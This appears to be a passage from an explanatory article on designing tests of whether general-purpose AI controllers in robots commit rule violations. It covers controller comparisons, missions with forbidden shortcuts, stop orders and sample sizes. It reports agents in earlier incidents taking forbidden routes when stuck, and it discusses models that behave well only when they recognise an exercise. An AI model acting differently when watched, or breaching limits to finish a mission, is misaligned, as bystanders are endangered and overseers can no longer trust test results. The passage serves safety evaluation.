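| A general-purpose model in full control | Whether general abilities add violations or prevent them |
| The same model, able only to cancel what the narrow modules propose | Whether understanding helps if the model cannot start anything |
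| A human operator | How often a person breaks the same rules |

Everything except the controller has to be equal, especially the permissions. If only the general controller has a radio and network access, the experiment measures the effect of access rather than generality. The testers would also list the forbidden actions beforehand, and people who do not know which controller was used would score the recordings.

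Easy missions would reveal little, since agents in the July incidents mostly went wrong when they were stuck. The set should therefore include:

- missions that become impossible by permitted means while a forbidden route stays open, such as a short cut through an occupied house;
- changes of setting that separate the intended goal from anything that earned the same reward in training, like the moved coin;
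- orders to stop halfway through;
- requests from other robots to help with something outside the mission.

The testers would also need about 285 missions for each controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between a violation rate of 1 percent and one of 5 percent. The scenarios would have to vary, because the same software tends to make the same mistake when a scenario is repeated. The testers could run most of the missions in simulation and a smaller number on real hardware to check that the results hold.

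A simple count of violations could be misleading. Suppose the narrow controller completes 40 of 100 missions and commits two violations, while the general one completes 80 of 100 and commits four. The general controller breaks the rules twice as often per mission attempted but equally often per mission completed. Testers would have to report both rates and how serious each violation was, since shooting a bystander is far worse than driving through a garden.

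Testers should also run the general controller with and without its normal safeguards. OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that the safeguards could matter more than the choice of model. If violations did occur, testers would then need to find the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see what changes. An army could similarly test whether combat training caused the violations by comparing two copies of a model that differ only in that training.

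The hardest problem is that a general controller may recognise that it is in an exercise. Actors and laser guns are obvious clues, and it might behave well only because it knows someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believed the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Testers could vary how realistic the exercise looks and check whether violations increase as the clues disappear.
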